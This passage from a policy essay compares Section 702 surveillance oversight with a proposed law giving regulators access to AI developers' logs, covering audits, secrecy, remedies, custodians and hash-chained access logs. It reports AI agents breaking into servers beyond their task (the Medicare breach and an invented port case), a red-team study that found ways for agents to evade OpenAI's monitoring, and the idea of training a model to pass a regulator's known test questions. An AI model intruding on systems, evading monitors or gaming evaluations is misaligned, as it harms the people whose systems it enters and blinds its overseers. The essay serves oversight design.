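These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply the real ones for the filtering tool. Even the second column depends on what "improper" means. NSD thought most searches with the tool would have met the basic standard, which would make the third row plausible. But a missing approval also counts as a violation in the 98.5% rate. By that test, almost every search that used the tool to pick out an American after April 2024 would have failed, as in the last row.

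Someone has to look for ways of searching that leave no record, because reading the recorded queries more carefully won't reveal them. FBI and NSD staff told the inspector general that a test version of the FBI's main search system would help them find features that might not comply with the rules, but the system is too old to support one. ODNI studied whether the FBI could monitor compliance in near real time, and concluded in May 2025 that it lacked the resources to do this within a year.

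A log regulator would be starting with new software, so it could give its auditors their own access from the beginning. The auditors could insert a made-up user's chats, then try every menu, filter and AI assistant to see whether any showed those chats without requiring approval. They should also draw their samples from everything officials opened, however an official had labeled the search.

### Fewer auditors

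PCLOB normally has five members. In December 2024 it still had enough members to authorise its latest review of Section 702. The Trump administration removed the three Democrats the following month, and by April 2026 the only member left was Beth Williams, a Republican. Its staff published the review's report without a board vote, under a policy the board had adopted in October 2024.

Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told Nextgov/FCW that Congress had designed the board to be independent and to have several members, and that it no longer met either condition. The loss of disagreement may matter most. The 2026 report has no dissent, whereas in 2023 the board split three to two over whether a court should approve the FBI's access to query results, and readers could compare the two sides' arguments.

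The report also relies heavily on what the agencies told its authors. For example, the public version says that the Justice Department reports keeping its commitments on how the government would use the broader 2024 definition of a provider. That statement comes from the department under review, and the public can't tell whether anyone tested it, though the classified version may contain more.

In March 2025 the FBI told staff of its Office of Internal Auditing that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the next month. Reports that the FBI had closed the office were only partly right, because the auditing continued. PCLOB says the office has kept its function and a team of seven auditors.

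During the inspector general's review, the FBI unit that audits national security work had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. The contractors' contract was due to end in 2026, which would remove half of the unit. It is unclear whether the FBI has replaced them.

The legal duty to audit every U.S. person query was also due to end by 20 April 2026, almost two months before Section 702 lapsed. The inspector general had urged NSD to keep reviewing all of these queries anyway, and the FBI said it would keep working with NSD to do so. It isn't clear whether the full audits have continued. They are still needed, because the agencies can go on collecting until March 2027 and can search what they already hold.

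The FBI keeps no record of requests for sensitive queries that the deputy director turns down, so an auditor can't tell what share of requests he refuses. The inspector general recommended recording them all and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI rejected the recommendation, saying it would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

All of these auditors except PCLOB belong to the agencies that run the programme or to the department that defends it in court. The inspector general's office reviews the Justice Department independently but is still part of it. PCLOB is supposed to be independent, but it lost its quorum because a president removed members. A log-access law should therefore put at least one auditor outside the government's control, for example by having the legislature appoint and fund it.

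### Switching off the developer's logs

When a regulator tests a model on a developer's computers, the developer's logs would normally show what the regulator did. Article 2(3) of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could "track or record" the Commission's access to a model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

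A test is much weaker if the developer can watch it. Suppose the Commission asks a model 500 questions about growing pathogens to see how many it refuses to answer. If the developer can read the questions, it can train the model to refuse those 500 and leave it just as willing to answer others. It could also work out what the Commission suspects and prepare its defence.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit for access, so there will be a record of what it asked for. The Commission will presumably also keep its test results, because it would need them to justify a fine. But Article 2 doesn't require it to record what its evaluators opened or copied. If it did keep such a log, the developer might never see it, because a company facing a fine has no right to the Commission's internal documents.

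Outside experts' access can include model weights and the servers that host the model. If an expert copied a file unrelated to the evaluation, there might be no record of it on either side. That gap would be deliberate, unlike the one left by the FBI's filtering tool.

Under the words "to the extent necessary", the Commission could leave the logging of connections and file transfers switched on. The test questions need to stay secret, but a record that an evaluator connected at three o'clock and copied 40 gigabytes usually doesn't.

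A log-access law could go further and require a sealed log. The developer's system would record everything the evaluators did, but encrypt the record so that only a court or an independent auditor could decrypt it. The developer couldn't read the evaluators' questions during the test, and the auditor could later check whether the evaluators had stayed within their powers. The developer might still learn something from the timing and volume of the questions, but much less than from reading them.

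### Auditing the developer

Section 702's auditors check only the government's conduct. A log-access regime would also need someone to check the developer, whose records may be incomplete or misleading.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It describes four levels of assurance, rising from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. NSD's query audits are continuous, but they would be poor at catching deception, because the FBI supplies the logs and NSD can't inspect the system that produces them.

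A recent review shows what non-public evidence can add. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

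METR had also seen examples that the public version leaves out, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for giving auditors more than a company's published account. But even with this access, METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Auditors can learn more about a safeguard by trying to defeat it than by reading about it. For "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (METR, October 2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, when the testing began. OpenAI says in "How we detect frontier model misalignment" (October 2026) that it now monitors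 every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor who checked only the transcripts OpenAI monitored could have reported an excellent compliance rate while missing a whole category of activity. Auditors should therefore first request a list of every system that runs the company's models, including unmonitored ones.

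## Secrecy, public reporting and remedies

An auditor who finds a violation must report it to the court. Someone must then tell Congress and declassify enough for the public to read about it. Under Section 702, each of these steps could take from a few days to most of a year.

### The searches the NSA reported late

After Judge Bates's 2011 ruling on upstream collection, the NSA's procedures prohibited analysts from searching the messages collected this way for Americans' names or addresses, but analysts did so anyway.

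The NSA's inspector general reported on the problem on 7 January 2016, after examining searches about Americans whom the government was targeting under other parts of FISA. According to Lawfare, the improper searches were "widespread at all periods of review". The public still doesn't know how many there were, because the released opinion leaves out the numbers.

Another nine and a half months passed before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned how common the searches were. The government submitted its yearly package in September 2016, and on 4 October Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing partly about compliance, at which the government didn't mention the inspector general's review. According to the court's April 2017 opinion, the government told her about the review orally on 24 October and in writing on 26 October, her deadline for ruling on the package. If it had waited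 until the end of that week, she might well have approved the procedures without knowing that analysts were ignoring them.

Collyer accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* gives a milder account, in which the Justice Department and ODNI learned in October 2016 of "additional information" about incidents that the government had already reported. If that is right, most of the delay happened inside the NSA. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the agency to explain it at a hearing in 2017, and emptywheel's blog post *NSA’s Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer’s “Lack of Candor” Accusations* criticizes the answer.

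The judge's next steps were fairly effective. She put off her ruling until the end of January, and when the government asked for another extension, to 26 May, she gave it only until 28 April. The old certifications stayed in force, so the NSA lost no intelligence in the meantime. But it had to keep answering her questions, and in March it offered to give up "about" collection. She approved the revised package on 26 April 2017, and ODNI published her opinion about two weeks later.

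### The opinion of 17 March 2026

The FISC's 2026 opinion reportedly objects to the agencies' filtering tools. Congress received it within weeks, but the public still hasn't seen it.

The Justice Department delivered the opinion to Congress in April. Wyden held up a short extension of Section 702 to try to get the opinion declassified before the Senate voted on renewal. On 30 April he settled for a letter from Cotton and Warner, the leaders of the intelligence committee. In the letter, reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), the two senators told the administration that they "expect" it to release the opinion within 15 days.

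The letter had no legal force. The Senate passed the extension before the 15 days ran out, and the administration let the 15 May deadline pass. On 3 June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that he had left a classified letter describing the court's findings at Senate Security, an office where senators and cleared staff can read secret documents. Senators could read the letter before voting, but they couldn't cite it to anyone when explaining their votes. Wyden then proposed a five-week extension with some transparency measures. Cotton blocked it, according to *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), and the law lapsed.

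There was also a statutory deadline. The Director of National Intelligence has to review significant FISC opinions for release within 180 days, which in this case meant by 13 September. In July, senators asked Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, in writing whether he would meet the deadline, and he answered "Yes", according to VPNLab's *Senators*. Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, would only say that the government was "working arduously" on it. They missed the deadline. (Even if the 180 days ran from the start of the review, which was under way by 30 April, they would have ended by 27 October.)

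EPIC asked ODNI for the opinion on 7 October under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. ODNI agreed on 15 October to fast-track the request but then ignored EPIC's emails of 30 October and 16 November, and EPIC sued on 24 November (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the opinion was still unpublished on 4 December.

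| Stage | NSA searches | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| From discovery to telling the FISC | Nine and a half months | Unknown for the tools in the ruling |
| From telling the FISC to a ruling | Six months | Unknown |
| From the ruling to Congress | ODNI says the NSA told oversight bodies, but gives no date | Two to six weeks |
| From the ruling to publication | About two weeks | More than 37 weeks so far |

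The government seems to have given no public reason for missing the deadline. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that neither ODNI nor the Justice Department immediately answered questions. The law lets the government withhold an opinion to protect national security, but the Attorney General must then publish an unclassified summary of the court's legal reasoning. No such summary seems to have appeared.

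A pending appeal may partly explain the delay. The Justice Department is challenging parts of the ruling, according to a written question from Senator Alex Padilla. The government also waited for an appeal to finish before it released the 2022 ruling in favour of the unnamed company. This explanation is a guess, and an appeal wouldn't excuse missing a deadline set by law.

When ODNI published Collyer's opinion in 2017, the NSA had already fixed the problem and could present the story as a success. The 2026 opinion describes a problem that the government disputes, at a time when the government wants Section 702 renewed without a warrant requirement. A declassification rule that leaves the timing to the executive branch will probably lead to faster publication when the news is good for the government.

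*Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Senator Wyden has referred to another example of "secret law" under Section 702 that successive administrations have refused for years to declassify.

### Why people seldom got a remedy

Suppose an FBI agent improperly reads the emails of the freight broker in Houston. The FBI doesn't tell her, and her email company doesn't know. If an auditor finds the violation, the FBI may retrain the agent, but nobody notifies the broker, so most people in her position will never know they have a reason to call a lawyer.

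A person who sues because she suspects she has been surveilled under Section 702 must first prove standing, which means showing that the surveillance has injured her or is about to. The Supreme Court made this very difficult in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to the kind of foreigners the government was likely to target. The Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending".

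The majority listed what would have to happen before the plaintiffs were harmed: the government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get the FISC's approval and succeed in collecting messages, and the plaintiffs' own messages would have to be among them. The plaintiffs also argued that they had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by flying abroad to speak to people in person. The Court replied that spending money because they feared surveillance didn't give them standing.

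This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the programme's scale. The programme has about 350,000 targets, so the government has very likely collected at least one call by a lawyer who often phones the relatives of terrorism suspects abroad. But she can't say which call, and the government won't confirm the collection.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got further with its argument that it exchanged so much traffic with the rest of the world that upstream collection must have copied some of it. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that Wikimedia had enough evidence of this to go to trial on standing, but it ended the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would harm national security. The judges thought the government couldn't defend itself without revealing how the collection worked. The Supreme Court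 declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

FISA lets a judge examine secret surveillance evidence in private, but in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a case about an informant in Californian mosques, the Supreme Court held that this procedure doesn't displace the state secrets privilege. A plaintiff may therefore lose because the evidence needed to establish standing is secret.

### Notice to defendants

Criminal defendants were supposed to be the exception, because the government must notify them before it uses evidence "obtained or derived from" Section 702. The majority in *Clapper* pointed to this rule as proof that someone could challenge the law.

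At that point, however, nearly five years after Section 702 took effect, prosecutors had not given any defendant such a notice. The Justice Department had been reading "derived from" narrowly. If agents used Section 702 emails to get an individual FISA order and prosecutors then used evidence from that order at trial, the prosecutors disclosed only the order. The Solicitor General had told the justices that defendants would get notice, and he objected when he learned that they weren't getting it. The department changed its policy and sent the first notice in October 2013. Hasbajrami received his in 2014.

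Few notices have become publicly known since then, covering perhaps ten defendants in all. This may be partly because most intelligence is never used in court. But the Justice Department once defined "derived from" too narrowly and could do so again, and a defendant can't easily check whether it has.

Notice doesn't guarantee that a defendant will see the surveillance documents or get the evidence excluded. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the documents without the defence. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show FISA documents to a defendant's lawyers, who had security clearances, but an appeals court reversed her the same year. Hasbajrami, who has done about as well as any defendant, eventually won his argument about queries but still didn't get the evidence excluded.

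### What did work

With individual remedies so weak, most of the pressure for reform came from publicity and from Congress.

The yearly statistics let outsiders see the rise in targets and the fall in FBI queries. There is less reason to think they caused that fall, because the FBI had changed its default setting before the first public count of its queries about Americans came out in 2022. Counts also don't show why searches rise or fall. Wyden told colleagues that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why.

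Published opinions were more useful because they described what agents had done. A search for 19,000 political donors is easy to understand, whereas few people would have objected to a compliance rate of 96%. Publication has often depended on outside pressure, though. The government released Bates's 2011 opinion in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a freedom of information lawsuit. Asking the FISC directly hasn't worked as well. *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (Donohue, 2018) records that in January 2017 the court dismissed an ACLU motion for the release of its rulings on bulk collection. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear a later stage of the dispute.

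Members of Congress can see more than the public, but only under conditions set by the executive branch. The Justice Department's procedures for attending FISC proceedings prohibit taking notes. Senators Grassley and Durbin called this rule unnecessary because cleared staff already keep classified notebooks.

The expiry date probably had the most effect. Because of it, the government had to ask Congress to renew Section 702 in 2012, 2018, 2024 and 2026. The 2018 renewal restricted "about" collection, and the 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. Without the April 2026 deadline, Wyden would have had little leverage to get even a letter about the secret opinion.

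But an expiry date guarantees only a debate. Supporters of surveillance can use the deadline too, as they did in 2024 when Congress widened the definition of a provider. They can also put an extension into a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did for four months in the 2023 defence bill. And because collection continued after the law expired, the lapse put less pressure on the government than it appeared to.

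A log-access law could make better use of the same idea by having the court's approval of a regulator's procedures expire after a year, and letting no new approval take effect until the public can read the previous opinion. The regulator would then have a strong reason to publish the opinion if it wanted to keep its powers.

### Who would learn that a regulator had misused AI logs

In the earlier example, an official searches a regulator's 5,000 test chats for critics of the government. He might read one in which a woman asks about a lump and complains about the health minister.

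Under the EU's rules, the developer might learn some of what is in the case file, but only late. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation gives a developer access to the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, which come before any fine. If the Commission closes the case before then, the developer has no right to see the file. Otherwise, it gets the documents that the findings mention, minus other people's confidential information. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest without redactions, but they can't pass it on to the developer.

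These rules are quite generous compared with what Yahoo got. They should help a developer contest a fine, but they are much less likely to expose the official. The developer can't see the Commission's internal documents, which would probably include any record of his searches. Its lawyers will also be looking for ways to defend it, and evidence of an intrusion on one user may not help them.

If others may get access to documents or information in a case, Article 9 of the regulation does require the Commission to inform the "originators". It isn't clear whether users count as originators. The woman wrote her half of the chat, but the developer supplied it, and the word more naturally suggests companies that hand over their own documents. Even if she counts, the notice would tell her that the developer's side may see the chat, but not that an official had read it or why.

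She may do better under the EU's general data protection rules, which bind the Commission too. They usually require an institution to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A regulator with thousands of chats and no names would very likely rely on that exception. She could complain to the independent European Data Protection Supervisor, but only if she suspected that the regulator had her data.

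The American state laws leave a different gap. California and New York keep developers' quarterly risk summaries confidential, and California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. This secrecy has good reasons, since a report may describe a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed. California plans to publish yearly totals without company names. But suppose a developer reports that an internal agent copied thousands of users' chats to an outside server. If the state decides to do nothing, the users won't learn of the incident through the reporting law, and the public won't be able to use it to judge whether the state should have acted.

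| Who might learn of a misuse | Section 702 | EU regulation of July 2026 | California and New York reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It doesn't learn of queries | It may see the case file after preliminary findings, but not internal documents | It knows what it reported, but not what officials did with the report |
| The person whose words officials read | Only if prosecutors use the evidence and give notice | No clear right to be told | No right to be told |

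File access and confidentiality protect the company and its information, but neither ensures that a user learns a stranger has read about her health. A log-access law would therefore need a separate duty to notify users.

Notifying users should be much easier than under Section 702. The NSA can't write to a target without ending the surveillance, but a regulator testing a filter has no need to hide the test once it is over. The regulator could give the developer the reference numbers of the chats that officials opened, and the developer could email the account holders without the regulator learning their names. For a sample of 5,000 chats, this would cost almost nothing. Some users would find the email alarming, and a few might stop telling chatbots about their health. That is a real drawback, but these users would be reacting to the fact that officials had opened their chats.

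The notice should be based on a complete record of what officials opened, kept by software they can't edit. Otherwise the official who searched for critics could leave the woman's chat off the list. If a judge allows a delay, for example because a user is under investigation for making a pathogen, the delay should have an end date.

A notice would give the woman the proof that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked. The law could let her sue if the official had no proper purpose, and set a minimum payment so that she wouldn't have to put a dollar value on her embarrassment. The regulator might object that a trial would reveal the developer's trade secrets, but judges routinely protect trade secrets by sealing documents, usually without having to dismiss the case.

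The court should also control the publication of its opinions. The regulator could have 30 days to propose redactions, after which the judge would decide on them and publish. If the regulator missed the deadline, the judge would publish anyway, removing only users' personal details and any unfixed security flaws. Officials who wanted an opinion kept secret would then have to give a judge their reasons, which no one has been able to get from them for the opinion of 17 March.

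## An AI log inspection worked through from order to audit

This inspection is invented, though parts of it resemble the Medicare breach. One night in March, a frontier developer's internal agent is researching shipping costs when it gets into a port's booking server and reads files that aren't public. The law requires the developer to report such an incident within 72 hours, but the developer reports nothing. In May the port's engineers trace the intrusion to the developer's computers and call the regulator.

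The regulator wants every transcript of the agent's work from the two weeks around the intrusion. It also wants the conversations of 500 customers who used the same model to visit ports' websites in that period, in case the model broke into something while working for them. One of these customers is a union organiser planning a strike at the port.

### Under rules copied from Section 702

A literal copy of Section 702 wouldn't work, because the law allowed agencies to target only foreigners abroad and many of the 500 customers are American. This example assumes that the legislature drops that restriction, keeps the rest of the law and applies the limits on queries to every customer. Dropping the restriction removes the law's main protection for Americans.

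A court approved the regulator's general procedures in January, so the regulator doesn't have to show a judge why it suspects this developer. It sends the developer an order, then the agent's name and 500 account numbers. An official has written a reason for choosing each account, and a colleague has checked that each reason includes a citation. The developer must comply at once unless it persuades the court to change the order.

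The developer copies the records into the regulator's database but leaves out the three transcripts that show the agent inside the port's server. The court never sees those transcripts, and the auditors check only the regulator. Comparing the database with the port's own server records would reveal the omission, but the procedures don't require anyone to do this.

The regulator needed to know which servers the model contacted, but it now also has customers' chats, including an organiser's strike plans and bank statements that a divorce lawyer pasted in. Under a retention rule like the FBI's, it could keep unreviewed chats for five years.

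Some months later, an official who is friendly with the port's managers searches for the organiser by name. He writes that her account shows suspicious traffic, which is false, and a lawyer approves the search. An auditor reads his explanation the following week and may or may not ask to see the traffic. If the official had instead asked an AI assistant which customers were discussing strikes, there might be no recorded search to audit, and in either case nobody tells the organiser.

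These rules would handle honest mistakes better. If an official mistyped an account number, reviewers would probably find the error when they later checked every selection, though someone might have read the wrong person's chats by then.

### With added safeguards

In the second version, on the day the port calls, the regulator orders the developer to preserve the records. The order doesn't need a judge's approval, because nobody reads the records yet. It works only if a retention rule has already made the developer keep the March records.

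The preservation order in the ChatGPT copyright case shows why the freeze should be narrow. As Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered even supposedly temporary chats and the outputs paying customers received through the API. Freezing two weeks of records from one agent and 500 accounts would affect far fewer people.

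The regulator then makes two requests, one for the agent's transcripts and one for the customers' conversations. It can demand the transcripts on its own authority, and the developer has a few days to challenge the demand before a judge. The main concerns with this request are trade secrets and missing transcripts. To get the customers' conversations, the regulator first needs a judge's approval, and an advocate argues on the users' behalf.

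The judge asks why the regulator needs whole conversations when it only wants to know which servers the model connected to. They agree on the connection records, which list the servers and times, with customers' names hidden. Six accounts show unusual connections, and the judge lets inspectors open the relevant conversations from those six. Nobody opens conversations from the other 494 accounts, including the organiser's.

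The table shows who would be likely to notice an error at each step.

| Error | Rules copied from Section 702 | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator has no good reason for the request | The developer, if it goes to court | The developer for transcripts; the judge for conversations |
| An official enters the wrong account number | An auditor, after the handover | The custodian, before anyone opens the chats |
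| The developer leaves out three transcripts | Probably nobody | An inspector who compares them with the port's records |
| An official searches for the organiser | An auditor, if the software records the search and the auditor checks the reason | The custodian, the same day |
| An official passes her chats to the port | Probably nobody | The custodian, if he tries to export them |
| The regulator delays an embarrassing ruling | Legislators and campaigners, who can only complain | The judge, who publishes it anyway |

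### Searching on the developer's premises

In this version, inspectors search the records on machines at the developer's offices and leave the archive there. They can take away only the pages they need as evidence. There is therefore no government copy of the archive for officials to search years later for another purpose, or for attackers to break into.

There is also a practical reason. To find out whether the agent broke into anything besides the port, the inspectors will have to search a much larger archive. OpenAI's investigation after the Medicare breach covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 15 months.

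A wide search can be worthwhile. OpenAI's September email to Services Australia described the intrusion into the Medicare server, but by the end of the month OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites". The email may have covered only the site that Services Australia ran. Even so, an inspector who asked only for the Medicare transcripts would have missed the other sites.

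The drawback is that the developer controls the building and usually the machines. In the same copyright litigation, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the newspapers' lawyers and experts to search its training data. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one machine, according to a court letter described in Austin (2024). By the time the lawyers filed the letter the following week, they and the experts had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November. OpenAI recovered most of the erased data. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) put the loss at a week's worth of search results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work.

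The reports call the deletion accidental, and it probably was. But a regulator that suspects a developer of hiding an incident can't run its inspection on machines that the developer's engineers can wipe.

Other audit proposals accept some version of this trade-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean rooms" and limits on how long and how fast auditors can read. The auditors in that second paper report to the company's own board, however, and a regulator shouldn't let a developer under suspicion set such limits.

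### An independent custodian

A custodian would be a small public body, separate from the regulator and the developer, that runs the search machines and holds the administrator passwords. This would prevent the developer's engineers from erasing the inspectors' work and the inspectors from copying files without asking. The custodian would also see each search and could stop it.

A financial surveillance programme has used outside overseers in this way for years. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data for tracing terrorists' money. Under a 2010 agreement with the EU, overseers can watch Treasury analysts' searches in real time, ask for more justification and block searches. SWIFT appoints three full-time overseers, and the European Commission appoints another.

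The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) says that analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021. The overseers checked every one within a working day, most of them as they happened. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. When they checked a search afterwards, the Treasury withheld the results until they had finished.

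That is about 9,900 searches a year, more than the 7,413 queries about U.S. persons that the FBI recorded in 2025. Payment searches are probably easier to judge than searches through people's conversations, but these figures make it hard to argue that outsiders could never keep up with the number of searches.

The SWIFT arrangement has weaknesses that a log-access law shouldn't copy:

- **The data leaves the company.** SWIFT sends large sets of messages to the Treasury, and the overseers then control only the searching. After a review in 2012, Germany's data protection commissioner complained that the public still had no indication of how much data this involved, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Ten years later the Treasury still wouldn't publish detailed figures, on the grounds that terrorists could use them to avoid detection.
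- **The check on requests may be too easy to pass.** Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each request for data is as narrow as possible. EDPS (2019), the EU's data protection supervisor, examined six of these requests. Its most important recommendation, Riehle reported, was that Europol should be able to ask the Americans for additional information when checking them. In the next review period Europol handled 33 requests and didn't need to ask for more information about any of them. The Treasury's paperwork may have improved, or Europol may not have pushed very hard.
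- **The overseers avoid checking the same search twice.** This saves time, but nobody can estimate how many bad searches a single overseer misses.

A custodian also has to inspect the systems itself. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, ruled that the intelligence agency MI5 had held data unlawfully for years without telling the outside commissioners who oversaw it. The commissioners had relied too much on MI5's own account of how it stored the data.

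The custodian would have to hire from a small pool of independent experts. The EU's rules for outside experts require the European Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer under evaluation, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can raise concerns about the expert's independence. The same checks seem a reasonable minimum for the custodian's staff.

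### A record that neither side can alter

Each time an inspector opens a record, the custodian's software writes an entry in an access log. Whoever runs a log can usually edit it too, but hash chaining makes later changes visible.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. If anyone changes even one letter of the text, the code almost certainly changes too. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself plus the previous entry's code:

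| Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14, inspector 3 opens transcript 88 | None | 4e1a |
| 09:31, inspector 3 opens transcript 91 | 4e1a | b07c |
| 10:02, inspector 5 opens a chat from account 212 | b07c | 19d5 |

Suppose inspector 5 had no reason to open that chat and later changes "212" to "221" in the log entry. The entry no longer produces the code 19d5 (real codes are much longer). He could recalculate the code, so the developer, the regulator and the custodian each save a copy of the latest code every evening. To hide the change, he would have to alter all three copies.

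The developer can hold the codes without seeing what the inspectors read, provided the software adds a random number to each entry so that the developer can't guess its contents. This solves part of the problem with the EU rule that lets the Commission have a developer's logging switched off. The running costs would be tiny.

The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records like this in 1991, and web browsers now rely on public logs of website certificates that use a related method. In 2021, one of these logs, run by DigiCert, failed its own checks because of a single incorrect bit, probably caused by a hardware error, and DigiCert had to stop adding to it. So a mismatch proves that something changed, but not that anyone changed it on purpose.

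Hash chaining also can't protect an entry that the software never writes. The FBI's filtering tool didn't record its uses as queries, so a chained log of queries would have shown no sign that they were missing. The software therefore has to record every conversation that appears on an inspector's screen, however it got there.

Automated analysis needs the same treatment. OpenAI uses AI to sift its 50 petabytes, according to *OpenAI affirme que son enquête sur les piratages commis par ses agents*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, and inspectors would also need to use AI. In the port case, a model might read the connection records of all 500 accounts and pick out the suspicious ones. Because the result singles people out, the law should count this as a search for them. The model would return only "six accounts match" until the judge had seen the reasons, which would add a day or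 two to the inspection.

### Checking random cases against the facts

An auditor from outside the regulator would pick, say, 50 entries from the access log and check the evidence behind each one. If an official wrote that an account showed suspicious traffic, the auditor would look at the traffic. At two hours per entry, this would take about 100 hours. Reading only the written reasons would be much faster, but the auditor would miss lies that sounded plausible.

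The EU's reviewers of the SWIFT programme selected 20 of the 29,807 searches and found no violations. This is decent evidence that violations weren't very common, but a sample that small could easily have missed a few hundred of them. If 1% of the searches had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 82% of the time. The Treasury also withheld some details of the selected searches because investigations were under way.

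The auditor would check the developer's records too, preferably against evidence from someone else. The port's server recorded 14 visits from the agent, while the developer's transcripts show 11. An inspector who compares the two will ask why three visits are missing from the transcripts.

Financial auditors have learned how much it matters to check a company's claims directly with third parties. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditors had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there.

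But an outside record won't always exist. If the agent had broken into one of the developer's own servers, the company might hold all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues think the two highest of their four assurance levels aren't yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception. These safeguards would make hiding the intrusion riskier, but a determined developer might still succeed.

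### Other uses and publication

Inspectors could use what they read only to investigate unreported incidents and the safety of the model. If the official wanted to give the organiser's plans to the port, he would have to ask the custodian to export them, and the custodian would refuse. This restriction has a drawback, because inspectors may find evidence of an unrelated crime and be unable to act on it unless someone's life is in danger.

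The bar must apply to the regulator itself. Under the EU's July 2026 regulation, people who obtain documents through access to the Commission's file may use them only for that case or related ones. That clause restricts the developer and its lawyers but not the Commission, although other EU rules do restrict the Commission's own use.

The judge would publish the rulings and a short report on the inspection 90 days after it began, leaving out customers' details and any security flaw the port hadn't yet fixed. The developer might face bad publicity before it had finished its defence, so the report should state clearly what the developer disputes.

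Even a cooperative review can be delayed if it has no fixed date. The first two joint reviews of the SWIFT programme were 20 months apart, but the fifth and sixth were more than three years apart, partly because of the pandemic.

### Would this be too slow?

A regulator may not have weeks to argue about connection records. If the agent is still inside the port's systems, or the same model is breaking into other companies, the damage could spread in the meantime. Developers also replace their models quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a major release about every 110 days, so a four-month inspection might not finish until after the model had been replaced.

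Much of the delay in the Medicare case had nothing to do with safeguards. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach, and the agency took another five days to confirm that the vulnerability was real, according to Information Age. A three-day wait for a judge would have added little to that. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's own procedures weren't designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind.

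Stopping an agent also doesn't require reading its logs. The regulator could order the developer to cut the agent's internet access the same day and examine the transcripts afterwards. This would need a separate emergency power with a quick appeal, since switching off a useful system on a false alarm could be expensive.

For agent transcripts, the safeguards needn't add much time once the order takes effect. Inspectors could start reading on the developer's premises the next morning, with the custodian watching, but only if the machines, passwords and staff were already in place. If the regulator had to hire a custodian after the port called, the safeguards would cause the delay that critics warn about. Keeping a small team ready for each of about five developers would be affordable, even if the teams had little to do in most months.

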